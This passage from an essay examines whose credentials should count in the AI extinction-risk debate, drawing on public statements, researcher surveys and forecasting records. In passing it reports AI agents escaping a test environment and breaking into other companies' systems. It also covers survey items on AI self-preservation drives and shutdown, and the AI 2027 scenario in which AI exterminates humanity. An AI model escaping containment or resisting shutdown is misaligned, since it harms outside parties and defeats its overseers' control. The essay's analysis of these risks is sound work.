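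An employer that drops its degree requirement may still find that most of the people it wants have degrees. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, a relevant work history and a strong technical background improve an applicant's chances. MATS accepts applications from anyone who will be 18 by the start of the program, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, but in an earlier call for applicants it described its ideal candidate as having research experience "generally at a postgraduate level". Kidd said that fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average.

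About half of Anthropic's technical staff have doctorates, a far higher share than among all adults. This could be because a doctorate teaches useful skills, because universities select able people, or because people with doctorates are more likely to apply. Under either of the first two explanations, an employer could learn something about an applicant from the degree, even if the study itself taught nothing.

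### What a counterexample can show

Olah's work without a degree refutes the claim that only people with degrees can contribute to AI research, but no single career can refute the claim that people with degrees are more likely to contribute, because that claim is about rates.

Most good AI safety researchers could lack doctorates even if people with doctorates were more likely to be good at the work. To use invented numbers, suppose 200 people with doctorates and 2,000 people without them try to become AI safety researchers, and 40 of the first group and 60 of the second turn out to be good at it. Then 60 of the 100 good researchers have no doctorate, but a person with a doctorate has a 20% chance of being good and a person without one has a 3% chance. A funder who knew nothing else about two applicants would have a strong reason to prefer the one with the doctorate.

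The funder's view should change once there are results to look at. Suppose that, whatever their education, half of the people who will turn out to be good researchers already have a replicated result, and only 2% of the rest do. Among people with such a result, we would expect 20 good researchers and about 3 others with doctorates, and 30 good researchers and about 39 others without.

| What the funder knows | Chance of being good, with a doctorate | Chance of being good, without |
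|---|---|---|
| Education only | 20% | 3% |
| One replicated result | 86% | 44% |
| Two replicated results | 99% | 95% |

The degree still matters quite a lot after one result but hardly matters after two. This is Yudkowsky's screening off again, with results in place of arguments. The last row assumes the second result is independent evidence, but both results may come from the same helpful supervisor or lucky choice of topic, so the gap would probably close more slowly in practice.

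In this example, people mostly remember the 60 who succeeded. They almost never hear about the 1,940 who didn't, because interviewers rarely seek out people who failed to become researchers. The list of 60 successes would look the same if 200,000 people had tried, but the success rate would be 0.03% instead of 3%.

Olah says that almost everyone who writes to ask him whether to go to university should go, because few people work hard for long without outside pressure. He noticed that some of the Thiel Fellows who thrived had finished undergraduate degrees before they were 20, and that many others had already completed large projects of their own. Kidd calls Olah a prodigy and thinks staying in academia through a PhD is a strong option for many people. Olah also entered the field when it was small and growing fast. MATS now accepts only 4% or 5% of applicants, so someone who copies his path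 today will face much more competition.

Selection can also make a degree look useless when it isn't. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, compares applications with mentors' later ratings in three cohorts. Education and the other application details together accounted for 8% to 34% of the differences in ratings, and nothing predicted the ratings strongly in all three cohorts. Scores on a standard coding test also hardly helped predict them.

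But each comparison covers only 55 to 67 people, all of whom had already won a place. Anyone admitted with little formal education probably had some other strength that impressed the selectors, such as an unusually good project. The less educated fellows might therefore do as well as the others even if education predicted performance among all applicants. The same problem applies to the coding test, since we can't tell from these data how the rejected applicants would have done.

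*Do application features predict post-program publications?* offers modest support for relying on past results. A reviewer's score for an applicant's earlier publications was the strongest single predictor of later publication in the two most recent cohorts. This isn't surprising, and publishing again is a narrow measure of success, but a list of famous dropouts can't provide this kind of evidence.

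### From studying models to judging catastrophe

Olah's results give good reason to trust him on how neural networks work, and some of the argument about catastrophe depends on how they work. Interpretability might one day directly answer whether training gives a model goals of its own, and whether those goals match what it was trained to say. Olah told TIME that with a great deal of progress researchers might be able to tell when models are actually safe, "or whether they just appear safe". If so, his field could answer Bostrom's worry about good behaviour in tests.

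Olah's skill helps much less with the argument's questions about politics and security. He can test a claim about a neuron repeatedly by changing the input and seeing whether the neuron responds. Nobody can practice this way on predictions of extinction, so people who are excellent at studying neurons may have had little chance to become good at forecasting extinction.

Olah said something similar at the Vatican. He told the audience that some people might think computer scientists like him were best placed to handle AI, and "they are mistaken." This was mainly because AI companies work under commercial and political pressures, which influence even people who sincerely want to do the right thing. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Olah's fortune is just under $8 billion, presumably nearly all in Anthropic shares. That is a reason to want independent checks on what Olah says about Anthropic's safety,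 whatever one thinks of his research.

Olah's example therefore helps Yudkowsky only a little. It shows that someone without a degree can still be worth hearing on AI. But Olah earned trust through work that other researchers could examine and repeat, which is close to what Karnofsky had asked the Singularity Institute for in 2011. Yudkowsky's reputation rests much more on arguments and a disputed record of predictions, which nobody can settle by running a model.

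## Two extinction warnings in spring 2023

In March 2023 Yudkowsky published his arguments in TIME magazine. Two months later, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement about the same danger. Journalists at a White House briefing laughed when a colleague quoted Yudkowsky. That September, the president of the European Commission read the statement to the European Parliament. The two texts made different claims and demands, so the difference in reception may not be due only to the signatories' standing.

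### The essay in TIME

On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky (2023) explained the same day, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, that he hadn't signed because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote that the most likely result of building a superhuman AI in anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

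He thought six months was far too short because AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, and making a superhuman system safe might take at least half as long. He also argued that a fatal mistake on the first attempt would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his plan, governments would shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold and keep lowering a cap on the computing power anyone could use for training. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war.

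TIME's author note said he led research at MIRI and was "widely regarded as a founder of the field". Business Insider called him an AI researcher. Neither description mentioned his schooling.

### The question at the White House

The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about both texts (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). He began with the letter, saying that a thousand "of the world's smartest people" wanted the government to regulate AI. Jean-Pierre answered seriously, citing the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a "comprehensive process" already under way.

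Doocy then said that "an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" expected everyone on Earth to die unless there was an indefinite pause. "Would you agree that does not sound good?" he asked. People in the room laughed, including Jean-Pierre, who remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. She repeated that there was a comprehensive process. Another reporter then returned to the case of an American detained in Russia, calling it "a little more serious topic".

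The comparison is useful because the same reporter put both AI warnings to the same official within a few minutes. It gives little support to the idea that people laughed because Yudkowsky has no degree. Doocy didn't name him but called him an expert and mentioned his institute, so the question gave nobody a reason to doubt his qualifications. Doocy didn't mention airstrikes either. People seem to have been laughing at a flat prediction that everyone will die, which Doocy had set up as a joke. It may also have mattered that a thousand people backed the letter, while the prediction came from one person.

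Some news outlets then focused on the laughter. Asher's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (2023), in The Independent, and Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* treated the exchange as comedy. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* named Yudkowsky and quoted his prediction more fully.

The proposal for airstrikes caused far more trouble among people who already worried about AI. In the comments under an EA Forum post with the essay's title, one reader expected the essay to damage the whole cause's credibility. Another said the plan made sense for someone who was more than 99% sure of doom, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who, like most AI experts, put the risk below 20%. Defenders answered that countries already consider using force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981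 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, and neither attack led to war. Another commenter replied that neither target belonged to a nuclear power.

One commenter showed the essay to four friends who had no connection with AI or effective altruism. The first couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone but took the danger seriously because experts did. The second agreed that AI needed safeguards but found the essay overwrought and thought its argument had missing steps. Four friends are not a representative sample of the public, but the first was relying on a belief that experts were worried, and the May statement was an attempt to demonstrate that they were.

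### Why one sentence

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released the 22-word statement on 30 May. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no law, treaty or pause.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that the statement was kept short to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about specific risks or remedies (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He hadn't wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because it would dilute the message. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private, and said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

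The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives a similar aim, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures were concerned. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. To see why this might matter, suppose 100 researchers are privately worried, and each would say so publicly if at least 20 others did. If each believes that only five others are worried, all 100 stay silent, which seems to confirm their belief. A list of 20 respected names can end the silence without changing anyone's mind about AI.

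The organisers first showed the sentence to a few famous experts, including Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. It then reached several large AI companies, where some employees signed. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. It published only the names of sufficiently prominent signatories, because the organisers thought this would give the statement more authority. The statement came out with more than 350 names.

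On the Center's page as it stood in January 2026, the list of signatories begins with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both professors who had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Next come the heads of three leading AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The page labels each person either an "AI Scientist" or an "Other Notable Figure". More than half of the first 50 have the first label, but Altman has the second. Russell is 29th, well below a congressman and Bill Gates, so the order, which isn't alphabetical, apparently reflects fame or office as well as expertise. Hendrycks is 50th, and Yudkowsky isn't among the first 50.

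The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had the heading "Top AI Scientists Warn" and pointed out that the signatories included the two most cited computer scientists, three Turing Award winners, and writers of the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning.

A few respected names on the list were enough to disprove the claim that only outsiders were worried. The list couldn't show what share of AI researchers agreed, because the organisers had chosen whom to approach and whose names to publish. Surveys are better suited to that question. The signatures also weren't independent, since some people presumably signed partly because Hinton had.

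The signatories did not endorse Yudkowsky's confidence either. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which many people would consider enough to make the risk a global priority. Someone who put the risk at 1% could therefore sign the same sentence as someone who put it at 99%.

### Scientists or executives?

Reporters didn't always follow the press release in putting the scientists first. Roose's headline credited the warning to "Industry Leaders", and DW's was similar (*Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) called the signatories "industry professionals" and named Altman and Hassabis before Hinton. *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023), in the specialist outlet AIwire, was closer to what the Center wanted and began its account of the signatories with Hinton.

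The executives' signatures made the warning easy to criticize. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, people on different sides of the debate thought some signatories had a credibility problem, because talk of extinction made their companies sound both all-powerful and responsible. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, bias and wasted energy.

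This suspicion is reasonable about Altman, who had told the Senate that AI needed regulation and supported government licences for makers of the largest models. Licences can protect companies already big enough to get them. But the suspicion doesn't explain well why Hinton signed, since he had just left his company, or why a climate scientist did. Even in Altman's case, it is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, and it doesn't show that AI is safe.

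Critics with strong credentials also disputed the claim. In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. They argued that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and that fully automating those industries would be slow and visible enough for people to intervene. They accepted some research on the danger but thought that making it a global priority would take attention from surveillance, disinformation and other present harms. Three of the four belonged to Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio is a professor, and the fourth was a vice president at Google, whose executives had also signed. Both institutions therefore had people on each side, so readers couldn't settle the question by deferring to either one.

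They also asked why anyone who believed in the risk wouldn't "preemptively bomb data centers". Yudkowsky's essay had linked that idea with the subject two months earlier, but the statement doesn't mention it. In July the BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, published its own letter. Fortune (2023) reported that the letter's signatories strongly disagreed with the doomsday predictions of Musk and Altman.

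The statement's effect on governments is harder to trace. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden earlier in May, so they didn't need it to get a hearing. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, quoted the sentence in her State of the Union speech that September, introducing it as a warning from leading developers, academics and experts. Commenting under the organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, one signatory later called the statement the most important on AI risk to date. The signatory almost always shows a slide with the text and selected signatories when speaking to officials and business leaders.

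### What the comparison can show

| | Essay in TIME | Center for AI Safety's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 |
| Speakers | One researcher | More than 350 scientists, executives and others |
| Claim | Everyone will most likely die | There is a risk of extinction |
| Request | A worldwide halt, enforced by airstrikes if necessary | That the risk be a global priority |
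| Reporters' labels | AI researcher, expert | Industry leaders, executives, researchers |
| Typical complaint | Too extreme, and could start a war | Self-serving, and a distraction from present harms |

The texts requested different things, which explains the complaints about war. Hinton would surely have faced the same complaints if he had proposed bombing data centres. But Doocy didn't mention the airstrikes at the briefing, so they can't explain the laughter there. The certainty of the prediction and his delivery are better explanations.

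The difference in demands also cannot explain why people called the May statement marketing. That complaint depended on some signatories having AI products to sell, and Yudkowsky had none.

Newspapers probably covered a sentence with so little in it mostly because of the signatories' standing. If Yudkowsky had published the same 22 words alone, editors probably wouldn't have treated them as news, since he had been saying much more than that for about two decades. Hinton and the company heads were warning about technology they had helped to create, which was newsworthy in itself. This is a guess, because the sentence was never released without the names.

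What a warning asked for also affected who would sign it. Altman could hardly have signed a demand to shut down his own computing clusters. The Center got its signatories partly by asking for very little, so some of the apparent advantage of famous names came from the modest text. The six-month pause letter was an intermediate case. It asked for something definite and had famous signatories but, according to Roose, few from the leading laboratories. Jean-Pierre still gave it a sober answer, so a warning didn't need the heads of AI companies to be taken seriously.

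Timing also helped the later statement. By the end of May, Hinton had left Google and Altman had testified to the Senate. The essay and the pause letter may have helped too, by making extinction a more familiar topic.

### Royals, laureates and employees

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn co-founded, released a Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. This demand is much closer to Yudkowsky's than the 2023 sentence was, though it does not mention airstrikes.

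The organisers wanted a broad range of people to sign this time. Anyone could, and the website later showed 134,015 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with religious leaders and politicians from left and right. The Future of Life Institute asked in its newsletter who would have predicted Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama, signing the same letter.

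News outlets put different names first. The AFP report on SpaceDaily opened with Prince Harry, the businessman Richard Branson and Bannon, and named Hinton, Russell and Bengio two paragraphs later. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also put the prince first. SiliconANGLE, writing for technology readers, named two scientists in its headline, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). Prince Harry's signature is evidence that concern had spread, but he has no special knowledge of whether superintelligence is dangerous. The statement sensibly left the question of safety to scientists.

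"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, came from a much narrower group. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that all 1,134 original signatories worked at companies building the most advanced AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026).

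The names were again ordered by eminence, but eminence now meant rank within a company. In a copy of *Pacing the Frontier* by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), four of the first five signatories are chief scientists or chief science officers, and the other is OpenAI's chief research officer. Amodei is seventh. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, listed in 2023 as Berkeley professors, appear as vice presidents at Meta and Google. Chris Olah, who has no degree, is 12th. Russell's Berkeley chair would not have qualified him to sign, although a recruiter at Anthropic qualified.

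Employees know things about unreleased systems that a professor can't, so there is good reason to ask them. But recent events also made their letter more persuasive. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the incident had rattled even Altman, who later said the industry might have to pace development.

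Anthropic's staff supplied 533 of the 1,134 original signatures, or 47%, so the total is a weaker measure of opinion across the industry than it seems. Across all the companies, 267 people signed anonymously. Readers can't look up these signers' degrees, past work or predictions, and can judge them only by their employer.

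## Forecasts by AI researchers and by outsiders

Many readers would treat a job at an AI company or a professorship in machine learning as the best available sign that someone can judge AI existential risk. Surveys of AI researchers help test this by showing how much they know about the argument for this risk and how much they agree with one another. Old forecasts also help, because we can now compare some of them with what happened.

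### Three winners of one prize

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, so their credentials in machine learning are closely matched. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, including 10% to 20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and less than 0.01% for LeCun. Bengio's figure is more than 2,000 times LeCun's. People on such lists don't all mean the same thing by catastrophe, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

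Siding with two laureates, Hinton and Bengio, against a third, LeCun, doesn't help much, because Hinton and Bengio often support the same warnings. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, has 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, an economist and a philosopher, but not LeCun.

In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He doesn't present this figure as a result of his research, and he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." If he is right, we can't use the knowledge that won the three men their prize to decide which of them to believe about extinction.

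### What Field's respondents knew

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looks for the beliefs behind such disagreements. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, of whom about 10% replied, and ended up with 111 respondents. Most of those invited had published at the NeurIPS conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge, who supplied most of the safety researchers. One year in a machine-learning job was enough to count as an "expert", which is a fairly low standard.

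The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their average answers were:

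| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

According to Field's abstract, 78% of respondents agreed with the last statement. But 43% said that catastrophic risks are overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. Someone can think that colleagues should pay attention to a danger and still think that Yudkowsky exaggerates it.

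Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and resist shutdown, well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and the rest knew a little about it. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, which is too low.

Even 63% is high for step 3 of the four-step argument. But 41% were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard textbook topic in machine learning, so not knowing a specialised term is fairly normal. People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. About half the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, and academics agreed nearly as much as safety researchers did.

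### Ignorance or self-selection

The respondents who knew the safety literature least were also the least worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, 15% thought that we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Those who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none).

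Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Krueger had made a similar claim in *Facing AI extinction* in April 2023, after ten years in AI research. He once assumed that other AI researchers had good reasons not to worry, but came to think the main reasons were cultural. Several waves of excitement about AI had ended in disappointment, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. When outsiders raised the danger again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant, though in his experience the researchers often did not know the arguments.

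Worry about AI could also lead people to become familiar with the subject. People who find the argument alarming keep reading about it, and some take jobs in AI safety, while people who find it silly stop after the first article. The two groups would then differ in familiarity even if reading never changed anyone's mind. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a self-selected audience at Harvard put the risk at about 50% on average before the event began.

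A handful of people may be responsible for much of Field's correlation. Safety researchers were about 9% of the sample, and each of their averages in the table is a whole number divided by seven, so there were probably only seven of them. Their average on whether risks are overstated is 1.7 points below that of academics. Suppose that they also scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity with instrumental convergence, that familiarity scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, and that familiarity and opinion were unrelated among the other 80 or so respondents. Opinions on the statement had a standard deviation of 1.19, so the correlation would be about

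−(0.08 × 0.92 × 2 × 1.7) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.16.

The familiarity figures are guesses, but if they are right, seven people, most of them recruited through a safety fellowship, would account for over two thirds of the result.

Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read, including an extract from Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* and a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. This counts a little against the idea that researchers are calm because they know little about the subject. The test is weak, though, because one short passage can do little to make up for years of not reading about a subject, and only 87 people got that far in the survey.

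Better evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its 2023 survey asked people how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, those who had thought about this only a little or very little gave a median risk of 5%, the same as the whole sample, and those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. If researchers were complacent mainly because they hadn't thought about the subject, the difference should have been larger.

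Self-selection therefore seems the better explanation of Field's correlation. But Field and Krueger still have a good point that a machine-learning researcher's rejection of an argument tells us little if the researcher has never examined it, whatever the reason. Worry from people who don't know machine learning well also tells us little, and the most concerned people in Field's survey knew slightly less about it than the others.

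### Thousands of researchers

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

The group published its next survey in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, got answers from 10% and analysed 1,580 responses. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, had doubled from 5% to 10%. Researchers answered in December 2024, so their answers can't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026. People at the leading AI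 companies are probably also under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

A median of 10% is far from LeCun's estimate and even further from Yudkowsky's. It contradicts both the claim that AI researchers consider the danger imaginary and the claim that they think doom is nearly certain.

Critics suspect that worried researchers are more likely to respond to the survey. AI Impacts answers that its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. The 5% median among respondents who had barely considered the subject is also a strong reply, since fear probably wasn't why they took part.

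AI Impacts also changed the names and logos on its 2022 invitations, using combinations of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and its own. This made no systematic difference to response rates, so researchers were apparently not much more willing to answer when they saw Oxford's name, or less willing when they saw MIRI's. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says it wasn't a careful experiment.

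The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. In the latest survey, the typical respondent gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the typical answer was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see how both dates could be right, and AI Impacts doesn't fully understand the difference either.

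The 2023 answers about extinction were similarly inconsistent. The median was 5% when the question was about AI advances in general, but 10% when it was about people being unable to control AI systems, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Different people answered the two versions, and a preference for round numbers may explain part of the difference. A separate study that AI Impacts discusses found a much larger effect. Participants who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates of extinction risk that were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts notes that it knows of only one study that found this, and that nobody has shown that the lower estimates are more accurate.

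These surveys are good evidence that many AI researchers take the risk seriously, but poor evidence of how large the risk is. They also show that extinction isn't most researchers' main worry. In the latest survey, 83% felt substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In the same survey, 34% wanted AI progress to go faster, and 34% wanted it to go slower. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A person can, without contradiction, give a catastrophe a 10% chance and worry more about something that is already happening, though most people would probably find that odd.

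Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, describes a smaller, more recent survey from October 2026, in which 103 researchers answered questions from the outlet Cybernews. About 30% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and a third found it somewhat plausible. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that concern hadn't faded.

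### Superforecasters and missed benchmarks

Skill at forecasting is another possible credential. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament lasting several months, in which AI experts and "superforecasters" tried to change one another's minds about extinction. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records, mostly on political and economic questions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor summarise the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology). The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, and few people changed their minds.

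People with a proven record were therefore about eight times less worried than people with knowledge of AI. But the Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, concluded that recent results on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, suggest that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the panel's experts in 71% of forecasts, and that the heads of the leading laboratories expect much more than those experts do. On this evidence, the lab heads' predictions deserve to be taken more seriously than their financial interest in them might suggest.

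Other groups made the opposite mistake. In a public survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents expected the best AI system to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn about half as much as the companies actually did. One participant, writing at Planned Obsolescence, found both errors in her own forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so those who volunteer for such surveys may have been more optimistic about the technology than the institute's panel. Critics have also checked individuals' claims against results, including those of Yudkowsky and, on language models, the psychologist Steven Pinker.

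A forecaster who underestimates AI progress may also underestimate the danger, but correcting the first error can have little effect on the second. Suppose a superforecaster puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the chance that powerful AI arrives by then at 50%. She therefore gives such an AI a 0.76% chance of killing everyone if it arrives, and convincing her that it will certainly arrive would only raise her overall estimate to that figure. Most of her disagreement with Hinton is about what such an AI would do, and no benchmark has tested that part of her forecast.

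### Kokotajlo's record and AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, relied on its authors' forecasting records more openly than any earlier warning about AI. It describes, sometimes month by month, how AI agents might take over programming and then AI research during 2027, leading to an intelligence explosion. In one ending, AI exterminates humanity by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. Vice President JD Vance referred to the scenario in an interview in May 2025.

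The announcement by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland describes Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI researcher "whose previous AI predictions have held up well". It says Lifland had worked on making AI robust and ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Neither description mentions a degree. Thomas Larsen had worked at MIRI, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander helped write the text.

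Alexander introduced the scenario to readers of Astral Codex Ten by praising Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like". His post, *Introducing AI 2027*, says that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then immediately takes this back and lists some mistakes. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He had also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which didn't happen.

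Kokotajlo wrote the post more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and so much of it held up that the forecast is impressive. It is hard to judge how impressive, because few other well-informed people wrote down their expectations in 2021 in as much detail. Alexander also already knew how the forecast had turned out when he chose to write about it, and people who made equally bold predictions in 2021 and got them wrong received no such introduction.

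Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that its pace roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Any detailed story is unlikely to come true as a whole. If ten independent steps each have an 80% chance, the chance of all ten is about 11%. This is a good reason not to treat the scenario as a prediction that everyone will be dead by mid-2030.

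Critics thought the scenario was far-fetched. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, reports that Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, thought that AI would need many more practical skills and that real-world inertia would delay any complete transformation. Another critic called the scenario's predictions "way off" in *My AI Predictions for 2027* and made competing ones, including that AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. Such predictions are more useful than calling the scenario fiction, because readers will be able to check who was right.

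### Reality at 65% of the pace

Early in 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* compared the group's predictions for 2025, from its AI 2027 scenario, with what had happened. It calculated how fast each measure had moved relative to the scenario, so that 1 meant exactly on pace and 0.5 meant half as fast. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
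|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the authors combined the measures. They averaged over categories, but a plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%. They rejected the plain average because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which they didn't want to dominate the result. They have since put the pace closer to 75%.

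One comparison also depended on the choice of curve. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. By that measure, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' model in which 2027 was the key year, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they originally showed readers, which contained an error.

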